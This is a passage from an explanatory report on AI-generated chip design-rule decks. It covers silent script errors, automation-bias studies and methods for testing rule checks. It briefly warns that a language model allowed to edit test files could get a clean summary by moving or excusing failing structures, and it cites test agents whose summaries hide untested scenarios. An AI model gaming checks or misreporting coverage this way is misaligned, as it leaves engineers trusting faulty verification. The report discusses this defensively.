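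Even the stated condition varies within the paper. The prompt applies the rule to parallel run lengths greater than −1, while the explanation in the text applies it to lengths of at least −1. The model's interpretation of the drawing gave a length greater than 0. On a grid of whole numbers, the smallest lengths that meet these conditions are 0, −1 and 1 respectively, so they describe three different rules. The difference between "greater than" and "at least" is a whole grid unit here, whereas it would be a nanometre in an ordinary layout.

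### How many scripts run but give wrong results

Kim and colleagues report the percentage of rules for which a script was correct and the percentage for which it crashed. The rest are silent errors, meaning scripts that ran but disagreed with the reference script on at least one layout. For GPT-OSS-120B's first attempts, the silent error rate is 100 − 32.5 − 48.5 = 19.0%.

The researchers also had each model write 20 scripts per rule and used an automatic method to choose the best one. The table compares the two approaches:

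| Model | Scripts per rule | Correct | Crashed | Silent error | Silent errors among scripts that ran |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 32.5% | 48.5% | 19.0% | 37% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Best of 20 | 63.8% | 4.1% | 32.1% | 33% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1 | 16.9% | 66.9% | 16.2% | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Best of 20 | 44.4% | 12.6% | 43.0% | 49% |
| Qwen3-30B | 1 | 14.1% | 61.9% | 24.0% | 63% |
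| Qwen3-30B | Best of 20 | 18.0% | 35.1% | 46.9% | 72% |

Choosing among 20 scripts nearly doubled GPT-OSS-120B's success rate, but it also raised the share of silent errors from 19.0% to 32.1%. Both rose because crashes fell by 44.4 percentage points, with 31.3 points going to correct scripts and 13.1 to silent errors. Crashes are easy to detect automatically, so the selection method can nearly always avoid one if any of the 20 scripts runs, but telling a correct script from a subtly wrong one is much harder.

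For a deck of 1,000 such rules, the first approach would leave about 485 checks that crash and 190 that are silently wrong. The second would leave 41 that crash and 321 that are silently wrong. The second deck is better, with 638 correct checks rather than 325, but an engineer who repairs its 41 crashes may believe the work is done when almost a third of the checks are still wrong.

These figures also show that a successful run is weak evidence that a script is correct. A first attempt by GPT-OSS-120B has a 32.5% chance of being correct before anyone runs it and a 63% chance if it runs, which is a useful gain but far from enough. For a script chosen from 20, the chance rises only from 63.8% to 67%, because the selection method has already removed most of the scripts that crash.

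Code that runs is more likely to be wrong when the rule is complicated. Among GPT-OSS-20B's first attempts that ran, 33% were wrong for rules from SkyWater's manual, compared with 75% for the invented rules with several conditions. So a deck for an advanced process could contain more silent errors than its crash rate suggests.

The true shares are probably somewhat higher, since Rule2DRC's success rates probably overstate how many scripts are correct.

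### Missed violations or false alarms?

A silent error can be a false alarm or a missed violation. Kim and colleagues don't report the two separately, but their F1 scores give some indication of the split.

A correct script scores 1 and a script that crashes scores 0, so the overall average gives an estimate of the average score for scripts with silent errors. For GPT-OSS-120B's best of 20, the overall average is 0.856, with 63.8% of scripts correct and 32.1% containing silent errors. The scripts with silent errors therefore average about (85.6 − 63.8) / 32.1 = 0.68. Missed faults or false alarms could each produce a score near this. A script scores 0.67 if it flags half of the faulty layouts and no correct ones, or if it flags every faulty layout and an equal number of correct ones.

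The same calculation for Qwen3-30B gives 0.30, which is too low to be explained by false alarms alone. A script that flags every layout produces the most false alarms possible, yet it scores 0.67 if half the layouts are faulty and 0.33 if one in five is. Unless fewer than one in five layouts in the benchmark are faulty, many of Qwen3-30B's silent errors must be missed violations.

Chang and colleagues report missed violations and false alarms separately. They tested code for seven rules on 207 cell layouts, although Kim and colleagues' comparison lists only 29. With a single plain prompt, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote code that missed violations for five of the seven rules. The code's average recall was 0.624, so by that measure it missed almost 38% of the violations. Of the other two rules, the code raised false alarms but missed nothing on one, and made no errors on the other.

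The average precision was 0.690, which seems to mean that false alarms were nearly as common as missed violations. But Chang and colleagues reproduce an evaluation report that lists a precision of 0.657, a recall of 0.489 and no false alarms. With no false alarms, precision should be 1. They probably averaged precision over cells and gave a score of zero to any cell where the code wrongly reported no violations. If so, the published precision makes false alarms look more common than they were. The scores in this report match those of plain prompting for one of the seven rules. The code for that rule therefore probably missed about half the violations but flagged no correct shapes, so an engineer who tried it on good layouts would have found nothing wrong.

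Results from seven rules and one old model show that missed violations are common when someone asks for a check and uses the first answer, but they can't establish the proportion of each type of error in current models.

### Have deck errors reached finished chips?

There seems to be no public case of a finished chip failing because of an error in its rule deck, or of an AI-written deck causing a financial loss. Kim and colleagues warn that over-reliance on generated decks may be unsafe if the decks omit or misstate rules, but cite no incident.

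The lack of reported failures is weak evidence that generated decks are safe. Foundries keep their decks and yields confidential, and a spacing limit that is slightly too low may raise the number of dead chips by only a few percent, an increase that could have many other causes. Generated decks are also new, and it is unclear whether any foundry uses one for sign-off.

A lack of public reports is weak evidence that decks have not failed. If one deck failure in 50 became public, there would be an 82% chance that nobody outside the companies involved would hear of any of the first ten. The one-in-50 rate is only an illustration, but the true rate may well be lower, because foundries and their customers gain little by publishing such mistakes.

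The lack of public reports is some evidence against a very large failure. If a wrong rule had ruined chips for many of a foundry's customers at once, the delayed products and lawsuits would have been hard to hide.

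## Do engineers over-trust generated work, and which ways of working reduce it?

Many people over-trust automated work, even when they know the tool makes mistakes. In a 2026 experiment, programmers fixed only 39% of the silent errors in code from an AI agent, and they usually felt confident in the code they left uncorrected. No experiment seems to have tested engineers on rule decks, and many participants in the studies used here were students, so the exact rates may not carry over to chip design. Deciding on an answer before seeing the AI's has worked better than reminders to check, which have mostly failed.

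### The flight-simulator experiments

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes an experiment in which 80 students did some of an airline pilot's tasks. Each student used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a map and a set of gauges. When the aircraft passed a marker on the map or a gauge entered a red zone, the student had to press the right button. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could miss events or give wrong advice, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

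The aid gave correct advice on 88 of the 100 events, announced nothing on six and gave a wrong instruction on six. The average results per student were:

| | Without the aid | With the aid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct responses to the 88 events with correct advice | 71.85 | 83.03 |
| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 0.18 | 2.44 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | Not applicable | 3.92 |
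| Correct responses to all 100 events | 83.68 | 88.67 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, which psychologists call errors of omission, compared with 3% for students without it. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, called errors of commission, even though the correct reading was on the same screen. Almost a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none.

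The students relied heavily on the aid even though they underrated it, estimating its reliability at between 81% and 82% when it was actually 94%. According to *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026), a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey attributed such errors to the way attention works rather than to carelessness. Skitka reports that a companion study also found automation bias in professional pilots working in pairs.

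An engineer who accepts a wrong spacing value in a rule deck makes an error of commission. Overlooking an omitted constraint is an error of omission, which is probably harder to avoid here than in the simulator. A student could see the red zone by glancing at the gauges, but nothing in the script shows that a rule is missing, so the engineer has to go back to the manual to notice it.

### What programmers overlook

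A rule deck is a kind of test, so work on generated tests is especially relevant. *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing* (Enoiu, 2026) lists twelve ways to rely too much on test agents, which are AI programs that write, choose or run tests and report the results. Several would apply to a generated deck. An engineer might accept the agent's judgment of which layouts should pass, treat a summary of coverage as proof, or assume that a regenerated set of tests still covers everything the old one did.

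In Enoiu's example from industrial control, one agent rewrites the tests after a change in requirements and hands part of the work to another agent, which reports no failures. That report covers only single interactions, and the summary hides an important scenario that nobody tested. The July 2026 paper has no participants or data, and Enoiu calls its claims interpretive until case studies exist. It lists things for engineers to watch for, but it can't show how often they happen.

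The most useful measurements come from an experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 36 people six short programming tasks each. In every task, a coding agent wrote a Python function, and the participant could read it, run it, change it or question the agent before handing it in. The participant also had to run a set of checks whose contents were hidden. Two of the six functions were correct, and two had errors that made the checks fail. The other two passed all the checks but had silent errors, which broke a less obvious requirement or caused a failure in an unusual case. The researchers told participants in advance that the checks covered only basic functionality.

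The participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent errors with usable results. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix the error, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed it, so a reviewer's confidence in a script is weak evidence that the script is correct. Some participants ran only generic checks, some never tested a case that would expose the error, and some saw evidence of it but misread it.

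An engineer who runs a generated deck on an ordinary layout and gets a plausible report is in much the same position as these participants. If ten of a deck's 1,000 checks are wrong and the engineer finds 39% of the wrong ones, about six remain.

That estimate may be too pessimistic for specialists. Dissanayake and colleagues don't describe their participants as professionals, and the more skilled programmers fixed more of the silent errors. The six beginners fixed 17%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Success rates also ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a different set of tasks would change the average.

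Large decks also call for caution because they take a long time to check. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent error and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Part of the difference is probably repair time. Still, at 10.8 minutes each, 1,000 checks would take 180 hours, or more than four working weeks. A team that generated the deck to save time may be reluctant to spend that long checking it. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026), a registered report, notes that developers tend to avoid the work of understanding code when their priority is finishing the task.

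People also check less as a tool keeps succeeding. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users before their experiment, and one said they examined the system's work at first, then decided it was good enough to leave alone. Checking less is sensible when a tool is reliable, but someone reviewing a mostly correct deck may be paying little attention by the time they reach a wrong rule.

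### Studies with professionals

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested 29 developers, 28 of them working professionals, with an average of 11 years' programming experience. The developers carried out 72 reviews of small programs into which the researchers had inserted quality problems, including logic errors. They started some reviews from scratch, some from a review written by GPT-4, and some from a review that listed every inserted problem and that the researchers falsely described as automated.

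The developers kept 89% of the issues that GPT-4 raised, but many of those issues may have been real, so this alone isn't evidence of over-trust. A clearer sign is that developers who started from an automated review concentrated on the places it mentioned, while those who started without one commented on many different parts of the code. The developers who had a review found more minor problems than the unaided reviewers but no more serious ones. They also saved no time, even with the complete list, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

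Siddique cites a larger field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. Current models can do more than the one in that 2023 experiment, but the problem remains wherever an engineer can't tell which tasks are beyond the model. Writing a rule with several unusual conditions may be one such task.

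In an earlier, widely cited experiment by Perry and colleagues, developers with AI assistants wrote less secure code but felt more confident in its security, according to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026). The assistant dates from 2022, so the result is weak evidence of how secure code from current models is. However, Dissanayake and colleagues found the same mismatch between confidence and correctness with a modern coding agent.

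Jha and colleagues also cite an audit that found at least one vulnerability in more than 90% of 200 applications made by "vibe coding", in which people describe what they want in plain language and leave most of the programming to an AI. Many hand-written applications have vulnerabilities too, and the audit had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the problem comes from AI or from over-trust in it.

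Other evidence suggests that developers are selective. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study by Sabouri and colleagues in which developers accepted suggestions readily at first but eventually kept only 52% of them. That figure doesn't measure whether the suggestions they discarded were the bad ones.

There is less evidence from everyday work than from experiments. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, acknowledge that most known cases of harm from over-reliance on language models are isolated incidents. They argue that this is partly because there are few good ways to measure over-reliance. They also expect that as models improve, the remaining errors will be harder to find because wrong answers will look more convincing.

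### How a draft can narrow a review

The developers who concentrated on the places GPT-4 mentioned fit a model that Siddique proposes for hazard analysis, the work of listing the ways in which a system could cause harm. In this model, reading an AI's draft makes a reviewer worse at finding what the draft leaves out. Siddique calls the effect the competence shadow and attributes it to four mechanisms:

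| Mechanism | What happens | Share of ability that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Framing | The draft suggests which kinds of hazard matter, and other kinds become harder to think of | 0.8 |
| Attention | The reviewer spends most of the time checking what the AI wrote instead of looking for what is missing | 0.3 |
| Confidence | The reviewer finds a hazard that the AI did not list, doubts it and sometimes drops it | 0.7 |
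| Time | Managers shorten the schedule because the draft took only minutes | 0.6 |

Siddique illustrates framing with a robot that helps elderly people at home. An AI trained on general robotics texts might list collisions and mechanical failures but miss hazards that arise when a person with dementia doesn't respond to a warning. A reviewer who begins with that list will probably think of more collisions instead of the hazards it missed.

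Siddique chose the estimates in the table to represent moderate effects and says that nobody has yet measured them in safety engineering. Multiplying them gives *s* = 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.10, which means that a reviewer would keep about a tenth of the usual ability to find hazards that the AI missed.

Let *A* be the share of hazards that the AI finds, *H* the share that one analyst finds when working alone, and *k* the number of reviewers. When people review the AI's draft, the expected share of hazards found is:

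*Q* = *A* + (1 − *A*) × [1 − (1 − *sH*)ᵏ]

Suppose a system has 100 hazards, of which the AI finds 65 and an analyst working alone would find 85. If the AI's draft had no effect on the analyst's thinking, the analyst would find 85% of the 35 hazards the AI missed, or about 30, for a total of 95. In Siddique's model, the analyst finds only *sH* ≈ 8.6% of the 35, or three hazards, for a total of 68, which is 17 fewer than the analyst would have found alone.

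By the same formula, the AI would have to find at least 84 of the 100 hazards for the review to match the engineer's unaided work. Siddique gives this threshold as 74, but that seems to be a mistake, because the review would then find only 76 hazards in total.

The alternative that Siddique examines most closely is for the AI and the analysts to work separately and combine their lists at the end. Since nobody sees the draft during the analysis, it can't frame the problem or absorb attention. The expected share is then:

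*Q* = 1 − *cu* − (1 − *c*) × (1 − *H*)ᵏ × (1 − *A*)

Here *c* is the weight given to blind spots that the people and the AI share, and *u* is the chance that they all miss a hazard in one. Siddique sets *c* to 0.3 and *u* to 0.4. For one analyst, this gives 1 − 0.12 − 0.7 × 0.15 × 0.35 ≈ 0.84, or about 84 of every 100 hazards caught.

Siddique also considers limiting the AI to clerical work, and having a person finish an analysis before the AI looks for gaps. With one analyst, the four ways of dividing the work compare as follows:

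| Way of working | Hazards found, of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| The AI writes a draft and the analyst reviews it | 68 |
| The AI and the analyst work separately, then combine their lists | 84 |
| The analyst does the analysis and the AI handles formatting and cross-references | 84 |
| The analyst finishes an analysis, then the AI suggests additions | 90 |

Siddique's comparison gives 88 hazards for separate work, assuming three analysts, but the figure of 68 assumes only one reviewer. Three reviewers would raise the 68 to 73, so with equal staffing, separate work leads by about 15 or 16 hazards rather than 20.

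Small differences between the other three rows mean little. When an analyst and an AI work separately and combine their lists, the result should include at least the 85 hazards the analyst finds alone. The model gives 84 because the assumed blind spots are slightly inconsistent with its other assumptions. The formula behind the 90 has no term for shared blind spots, which makes that way of working look better than it should.

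The evidence supports the direction of the model's effect more than its size. Tufano and colleagues directly observed GPT-4's review drawing developers' attention, but developers who started from that review did not find fewer serious problems. A drop would have been likely if the review had taken away most of their ability to notice other problems. The experiment was small and could have missed a moderate drop, and its programs were much simpler than a safety analysis. Still, a nine-tenths loss of that ability looks too pessimistic for code review.

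The formula also leaves out errors of commission. It assumes that everything the AI lists is a real hazard and that the reviewer keeps all of it, but a generated deck can contain wrong limits as well as omit rules. Reviewing a draft could therefore be better or worse than the formula implies, depending on how many wrong entries the reviewer rejects.

### Warnings, training and a second pair of eyes

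A team that wants better reviews will probably start by telling people to be careful. Skitka tested several versions of this on 144 students, who used the same flight simulator either alone or in pairs. Some students were told that they could verify the aid's instructions, and others that they must. A third group was also taught about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every instruction.

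Neither the on-screen reminder nor the order to verify had a measurable effect. Students taught about the two kinds of error followed fewer wrong instructions, but they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else. They followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students taught only that they could verify and 3.31 for those taught that they must. For a rule deck, this suggests that an hour of training on automation bias might help engineers reject wrong values but would do little to help them notice omitted constraints.

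Adding a second person didn't help either, since pairs made as many errors of both kinds as students working alone. If two people each miss 40% of problems independently, both should miss the same problem only 16% of the time, so the partners' errors clearly weren't independent. Both partners saw the same aid, and the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to work through. The result is weak evidence about two engineers who study a deck separately, but it is a reason to be wary of a second signature from a busy colleague who has seen the first engineer's approval.

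Labelling code as AI-generated is a milder warning. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) describes an eye-tracking experiment in which people reviewed four Python files with planted faults, for up to ten minutes each. Human developers had written all the code, but in one condition a comment attributed certain parts to a fictional AI tool. With the label, reviewers took longer but did not examine the code more closely. A comment at the top of a rule deck saying that a model wrote it may therefore slow the review without improving it.

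Accountability might work better, though the evidence is indirect. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists it, along with the task and the interface, among the factors that affect how strongly people show automation bias. In Skitka's first experiment, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility missed more of the events the aid didn't announce, with a correlation of 0.44. This doesn't show that the feeling caused the misses, since students who were paying little attention may have decided afterwards that the aid was responsible.

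### Deciding first, explanations and planted errors

Researchers have had more success with "cognitive forcing", which means using procedures that make people think before they see an answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which mainly concerns AI systems that defer to other tools, summarises earlier work showing that people over-rely on AI less when they are asked to decide before seeing its recommendation. For a rule deck, an engineer could read each rule in the manual and note its layers, limit and exceptions before opening the generated script. The engineer could then compare the script with the notes to see whether an exception is missing.

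Developers may not like working this way. In a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) compared a tool that presented an AI review at the start with one that answered questions on demand. The developers generally preferred to see the AI review first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. They were rating convenience and usefulness, however, not how many errors they caught. Starting with the AI's review may also save less time than it feels, since Tufano and colleagues found no saving even when the automated review was complete.

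*Trusting the Tool* cites one study in which explanations of an AI's answers increased over-reliance and another in which they reduced it, because checking the AI's answer was easy compared with solving the problem alone. This suggests that explanations help when they make the answer easier to check. A fluent paragraph saying that a script enforces the 0.850 µm margin around every pad would reassure the reviewer but could be wrong. A note linking each condition in the manual to a line of code would be easier to verify, and the reviewer could easily spot any condition without one. This is an inference from the general finding, and nobody seems to have tested it on rule decks.

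Planting errors for the reviewer to find is another possible remedy. Dissanayake and colleagues didn't test this directly, but their results on visible failures hint at what it might do. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came straight after a task whose checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second result comes from just six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for that.

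Across the whole experiment, participants did about as well on silent errors after a visible failure (40%) as before one (39%), so the extra alertness seems to fade quickly. One planted mistake at the start of a long review would probably not keep reviewers alert throughout, and it's unclear how often a team would have to plant another.

Feedback may have a longer effect. Participants saw the results of their first three solutions halfway through the session. Their success rate on silent errors rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second, while their confidence hardly changed. All of them received this feedback, so practice could account for some or all of the improvement.

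### The cost of rejecting good output

A team can also trust a tool too little. Ibrahim and colleagues call this under-reliance, and psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for the tendency to ignore accurate automated advice. An engineer who replaces a correct generated check with a handwritten one loses time and may introduce an error.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the United States Military Academy with the general public. Both groups rejected correct AI advice significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The rate of accepting incorrect advice was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other, far below the 65% of wrong instructions that Skitka's students followed. Those students were doing several tasks at once and had about ten seconds to react to a gauge, which may explain much of the difference. The newer study measured only errors of commission,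 so it can't show whether participants would have missed something the AI failed to mention.

The simulator results also show that abandoning a useful aid can reduce the number of correct responses. Students with the aid made about five more correct responses per 100 events than students without it, despite their errors of omission and commission. They gained about 0.13 correct responses for each event on which the aid was right and lost about 0.52 for each event on which it was wrong or gave no announcement. If people behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, the benefit would disappear once the aid failed on about 20% of events.

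The break-even failure rate for a rule deck would be much lower. The simulator calculation counts every error equally, but a missed violation at sign-off can cost far more than an engineer saves by having a correct check generated. A deck with many false alarms can lead to under-reliance instead. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often cause people to stop using an automated aid, and designers who get used to dismissing markers from a generated deck may dismiss the correct ones too.

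Ibrahim and colleagues suggest controlled studies with planted errors to compare how often people rely on an AI with how often it is right. Such studies could measure both kinds of mistake in a review, accepting a wrong check and rejecting a correct one. For example, a team could give a reviewer 20 checks it knows to be correct and 20 it knows to be wrong, without saying which are which, and record how many of each the reviewer rejects. If the team counted only the wrong checks, a reviewer who rejected all 40 would get a perfect score.

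## How is a rule tested with layouts that should pass and layouts that should fail?

To test a rule check, engineers draw small layouts, decide what the correct result is for each, then run the deck and compare its report with those results. Every rule needs at least one layout that obeys it and one that breaks it. Both are needed because a check that never flags anything would pass a test made up only of correct layouts, and a check that flags everything would pass one made up only of faulty layouts.

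Even one faulty layout can reveal an error that is hard to see in the code. In *Help needed with DRC enclosing check*, hwest (2022) asked KLayout's user forum about a script that was meant to check that one layer enclosed another by 2 µm. The user had drawn shapes that clearly weren't enclosed, but the script reported nothing. Like the faulty pad check, it lacked the second line that checks for shapes outside the enclosing layer.

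A contributor to IHP's open deck found a silent check in the same way. In *Add more Cnt rules*, dnltz (2024) submitted code for three rules about contacts, the vertical connections below the lowest metal, along with a layout that broke the contact rules. The check for one rule, Cnt.g1, reported nothing. Others on the project replied that the official deck didn't include that rule yet, and added it within two days.

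### IBM's SHAPEDIFF

Engineers at IBM automated the comparison in the 1990s. DeCamp, Earl and colleagues, in *Method for verifying design rule checking software*, a patent filed in 1998, describe a program called SHAPEDIFF. The process has six steps:

1. Engineers draw a test file with one row of structures for each rule, in the order of the manual. Structures on the left of the row break the rule and those on the right obey it. A rule has between two and about twelve structures.
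2. A checking engine runs the draft deck on the test file and saves each violation as a shape that marks its position.
3. SHAPEDIFF draws a boundary slightly larger than each structure and labels it with the rule name written in that row.
4. It lays the violations over the boundaries and records which violations fall inside which boundary.
5. It compares the rule names and sorts the results into five categories.
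6. It writes a summary with the category, the coordinates and the text of the rule. Engineers then correct the deck or the test file and return to step 2, until no unexpected results remain.

The five categories are:

| Category | What happened | What it means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intentional fail | The deck flagged a faulty structure | Correct result |
| Intentional pass | The deck flagged nothing on a correct structure | Correct result |
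| Unintentional pass | The deck flagged nothing on a faulty structure | Missed violation |
| Unintentional fail | The deck flagged a correct structure | False alarm |
| Missing boundary | The deck flagged something outside every boundary | An error that nobody planned for |

This is stricter than the scoring in Rule2DRC, which checks only whether a script reports anything on a layout. SHAPEDIFF also checks where the violation is and which rule it belongs to.

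DeCamp and colleagues say that SHAPEDIFF cut the time to verify a deck of several hundred checks from days to under an hour. That figure probably excludes the time spent drawing the test file, which SHAPEDIFF needs as input. They also say that a deck corrected this way will detect all error conditions, but the process can establish this only for the errors in the test file.

A weakness of the loop is that engineers can end it by changing the tests. A structure drawn to break one rule often breaks another by accident, so SHAPEDIFF lets engineers draw an extra boundary to mark the unwanted violation as one that should be ignored. In one of the patent's examples, this boundary covers the violation that the structure was supposed to trigger, so SHAPEDIFF reports an unintentional pass. The suggested repair is to move the structure to the side of the file for correct layouts, but engineers have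 to check the manual to tell whether this is the right repair.

DeCamp and colleagues expected people to make the repairs but noted that software could do it. If a language model is used to make them, it shouldn't have permission to edit the test file, because it could then get a clean summary by moving or excusing every structure the deck gets wrong.

### Choosing the layouts

A spacing check with a limit of 0.16 µm instead of 0.18 µm still flags a gap of 0.05 µm and accepts a gap of 1 µm, so the test gaps must be close to 0.18 µm to detect the error. Kim and colleagues drew tests for each operation in their SkyWater rules at the limit and one nanometre to either side of it.

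Of the three layouts, only the one exactly at the limit can distinguish "at least" from "more than". It's also the most realistic, since dense layouts have many gaps at exactly the minimum. For Rule2DRC's high-voltage transistor rule, it would expose the false alarm from the script that enlarges one layer and checks for contact.

Testing in steps of one nanometre can be useful even when a foundry allows shapes only on a coarser grid. Suppose a rule requires a spacing of at least 0.18 µm, but the deck wrongly sets the limit at 0.177 µm. On IHP's 5-nanometre grid, two parallel wires can be 0.175 or 0.180 µm apart but nothing in between, so the wrong limit gives the right answer for both. But two corners on that grid can be 0.14 µm apart in one direction and 0.11 µm in the other, which puts them √(0.14² + 0.11²) ≈ 0.178 µm apart in a straight line. That spacing breaks the rule but passes the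 wrong limit. A one-nanometre test would find this mistake, although the test layout would also break the grid rule, and the engineer would have to excuse that violation.

Kim and colleagues also drew topological tests, which vary how the shapes are arranged rather than the distance between them. For two layers, the main arrangements are shapes that lie apart, shapes that partly overlap, and one shape inside another. The advice hwest got on the forum shows why partial overlap needs its own layout. The first suggestion was the command `outside`, which selects only shapes that lie entirely outside another layer, so it would miss a shape that sticks out on one side. hwest tried it and still got no violations. The same person then suggested a subtraction instead, which finds any part that lies outside.

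### Why each condition needs its own test

Rules with several conditions need more layouts, as a rule in EEJournal's *Testing Out the Rules* illustrates. It concerns the tip of a line that points at the side of another shape. Either the line must be at least 0.080 wide or the gap must be at least 0.080 (the article gives no units). A layout breaks the rule only if both numbers are too small. The article tests the rule with three layouts:

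| Line width | Gap | Correct result | Mistake it would find |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.070 | 0.065 | Violation | The check is missing |
| 0.135 | 0.065 | No violation | The check ignores the line's width |
| 0.070 | 0.085 | No violation | The check ignores the gap |

With the first layout alone, a script that flagged every narrow line would seem correct, as would one that flagged every small gap.

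A script could get all three of these layouts right with the wrong limits. Its gap limit could be anywhere above 0.065 and up to 0.085, and its width limit anywhere above 0.070 and up to 0.135. Moving the layouts to the corner where the two limits meet narrows these ranges. On a grid of 0.001, the violation would have a width and a gap of 0.079. One correct layout would have a width of 0.080 and a gap of 0.079, and the other a width of 0.079 and a gap of 0.080. Any script of this form that gets all three right has both limits correct to within one grid step.

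The same approach works for rules with several conditions. An engineer draws one layout that only just breaks the rule, then makes one copy for each condition, changing only that condition by one grid step so that the copy passes. For example, IHP requires a gap of at least 0.22 µm if a Metal1 wire is wider than 0.3 µm and runs beside another for more than 1.0 µm. The faulty layout would have a width of 0.305 µm, a side-by-side length of 1.005 µm and a gap of 0.215 µm. The first copy would change only the width, to 0.300 µm, the second only the length, to 1.000 µm, and the third only the gap, to 0.220 µm. If the code applied the rule only to wires wider than 3 µm, it would miss the faulty layout. If it left out the condition on length, it would wrongly flag the second copy.

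Zelnik's company, Sage-DA (2014), sold a tool called DRVerify that draws such layouts automatically. When it announced the tool, the company warned that people who draw tests by hand overlook unusual cases and easily mislabel a layout as correct or faulty. DRVerify starts from a formal definition of the rule, which an engineer enters as a diagram, and creates layouts on both sides of every limit. EEJournal says these layouts are one grid step to either side of the limit, and also recommends testing the limit itself.

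Sage-DA called the tests correct by construction. They are correct relative to the definition, but if the engineer enters 0.070 instead of 0.080 in it, every test will be wrong in the same way. DRVerify offers some protection because it also shows people example layouts that obey and break the definition, and an unexpected example may reveal the mistake.

The tool can also find rules that conflict. Suppose another rule required every gap to be at least 0.09. The second and third layouts in the table would obey the first rule but break the new one. The first rule would be redundant, since any gap of at least 0.09 would also satisfy it.

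### Test layouts for the pad rule

Kim and colleagues' pad rule needs both kinds of test because the first line of its script checks the 0.850 µm margin of M4 and the second checks for any part of the pad outside M4. The layouts in the table have a 60 µm × 60 µm pad and no metal on M3, the layer below. M4 extends 1.000 µm past each side of the pad unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Test layout | Correct result | Result if the second line is missing | Other mistakes it would find |
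| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M4 extends 0.849 µm past one side | Violation | Violation | First line missing; limit of 0.085 µm; limit of 0.800 µm |
| M4 extends 0.850 µm past every side | No violation | No violation | "More than" for "at least"; limit of 0.900 µm; M3 in place of M4 |
| M4 extends 0.851 µm past every side | No violation | No violation | Limit of 0.900 µm; M3 in place of M4 |
| Pad partly outside M4, which stops 5 µm short of one side | Violation | **No violation** | Second line flags only pads entirely outside M4 |
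| Pad entirely outside M4, which is 10 µm away | Violation | **No violation** | Second line examines only pads that touch M4 |

Only the last two layouts reveal the missing line, however many margins around 0.850 µm an engineer tests.

The third layout adds little here, because the second reveals the same mistakes and one more. It would matter for a rule that sets an exact size, such as the width of a via, because a shape either larger or smaller than that size is faulty.

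The wrong-layer mistake shows up only because the test layouts contain no M3. If they had identical squares on M3 and the intended layer, as a pad with several stacked metals might, the script would give the right results while checking the wrong layer. A test layout should leave out neighbouring layers or give them different shapes.

### Damaging a correct script to test the tests

The last column of the table suggests a way to measure how good a set of tests is. An engineer puts one deliberate mistake into a correct script and runs the tests. If any result changes, the tests have found the mistake. If none does, either the tests have a gap or the change didn't affect what the script does. Software engineers call this mutation testing. Krinke and colleagues did the reverse when they tested Babylon, putting errors into a layout to see whether the script would find them.

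The score is the number of damaged scripts that the tests detect, divided by the number of damaged scripts that really behave differently. Swapping `separation` for its shorter name `sep`, for example, shouldn't count. The pad table contains nine different mistakes, including the missing second line. Different sets of layouts would detect the following numbers:

| Test layouts | Mistakes found, of 9 |
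| --- | --- |
| Margins of 0.500 µm and 2.000 µm | 3 |
| Margins of 0.849 µm and 0.851 µm | 5 |
| Margins of 0.849 µm and 0.850 µm | 6 |
| The same two, plus a pad partly outside M4 | 8 |
| The same three, plus a pad entirely outside M4 | 9 |

The first pair has one obviously thin margin and one generous one, as someone might draw in a quick trial. It would miss two thirds of these mistakes.

Even a perfect score covers only the mistakes that somebody thought of. Suppose the script measured the margin with `projection`, which ignores diagonal distances. All five layouts in the pad table would still give the right result. The engineer could find this mistake by cutting a 0.5 µm square out of one corner of M4. The pad's corner would then be only about 0.71 µm from the edge of the metal, measured diagonally, but the faulty script wouldn't report it.

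A team that has only a generated script can use this method without knowing whether the script is correct. If changing a limit or deleting a line doesn't change any test result, the tests don't cover that part of the script. But the method can't show that the original script was right. For that, the test results have to match the manual.

These tests don't take much computing time. Testing nine damaged scripts on five layouts for each of 1,000 rules would take 45,000 small runs. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues carried out about 158,000 runs in a little over three hours on a server, including the time the language model needed. At that rate, 45,000 runs would take less than an hour. People need much longer to decide the correct result for each layout.

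### How much time automation saves

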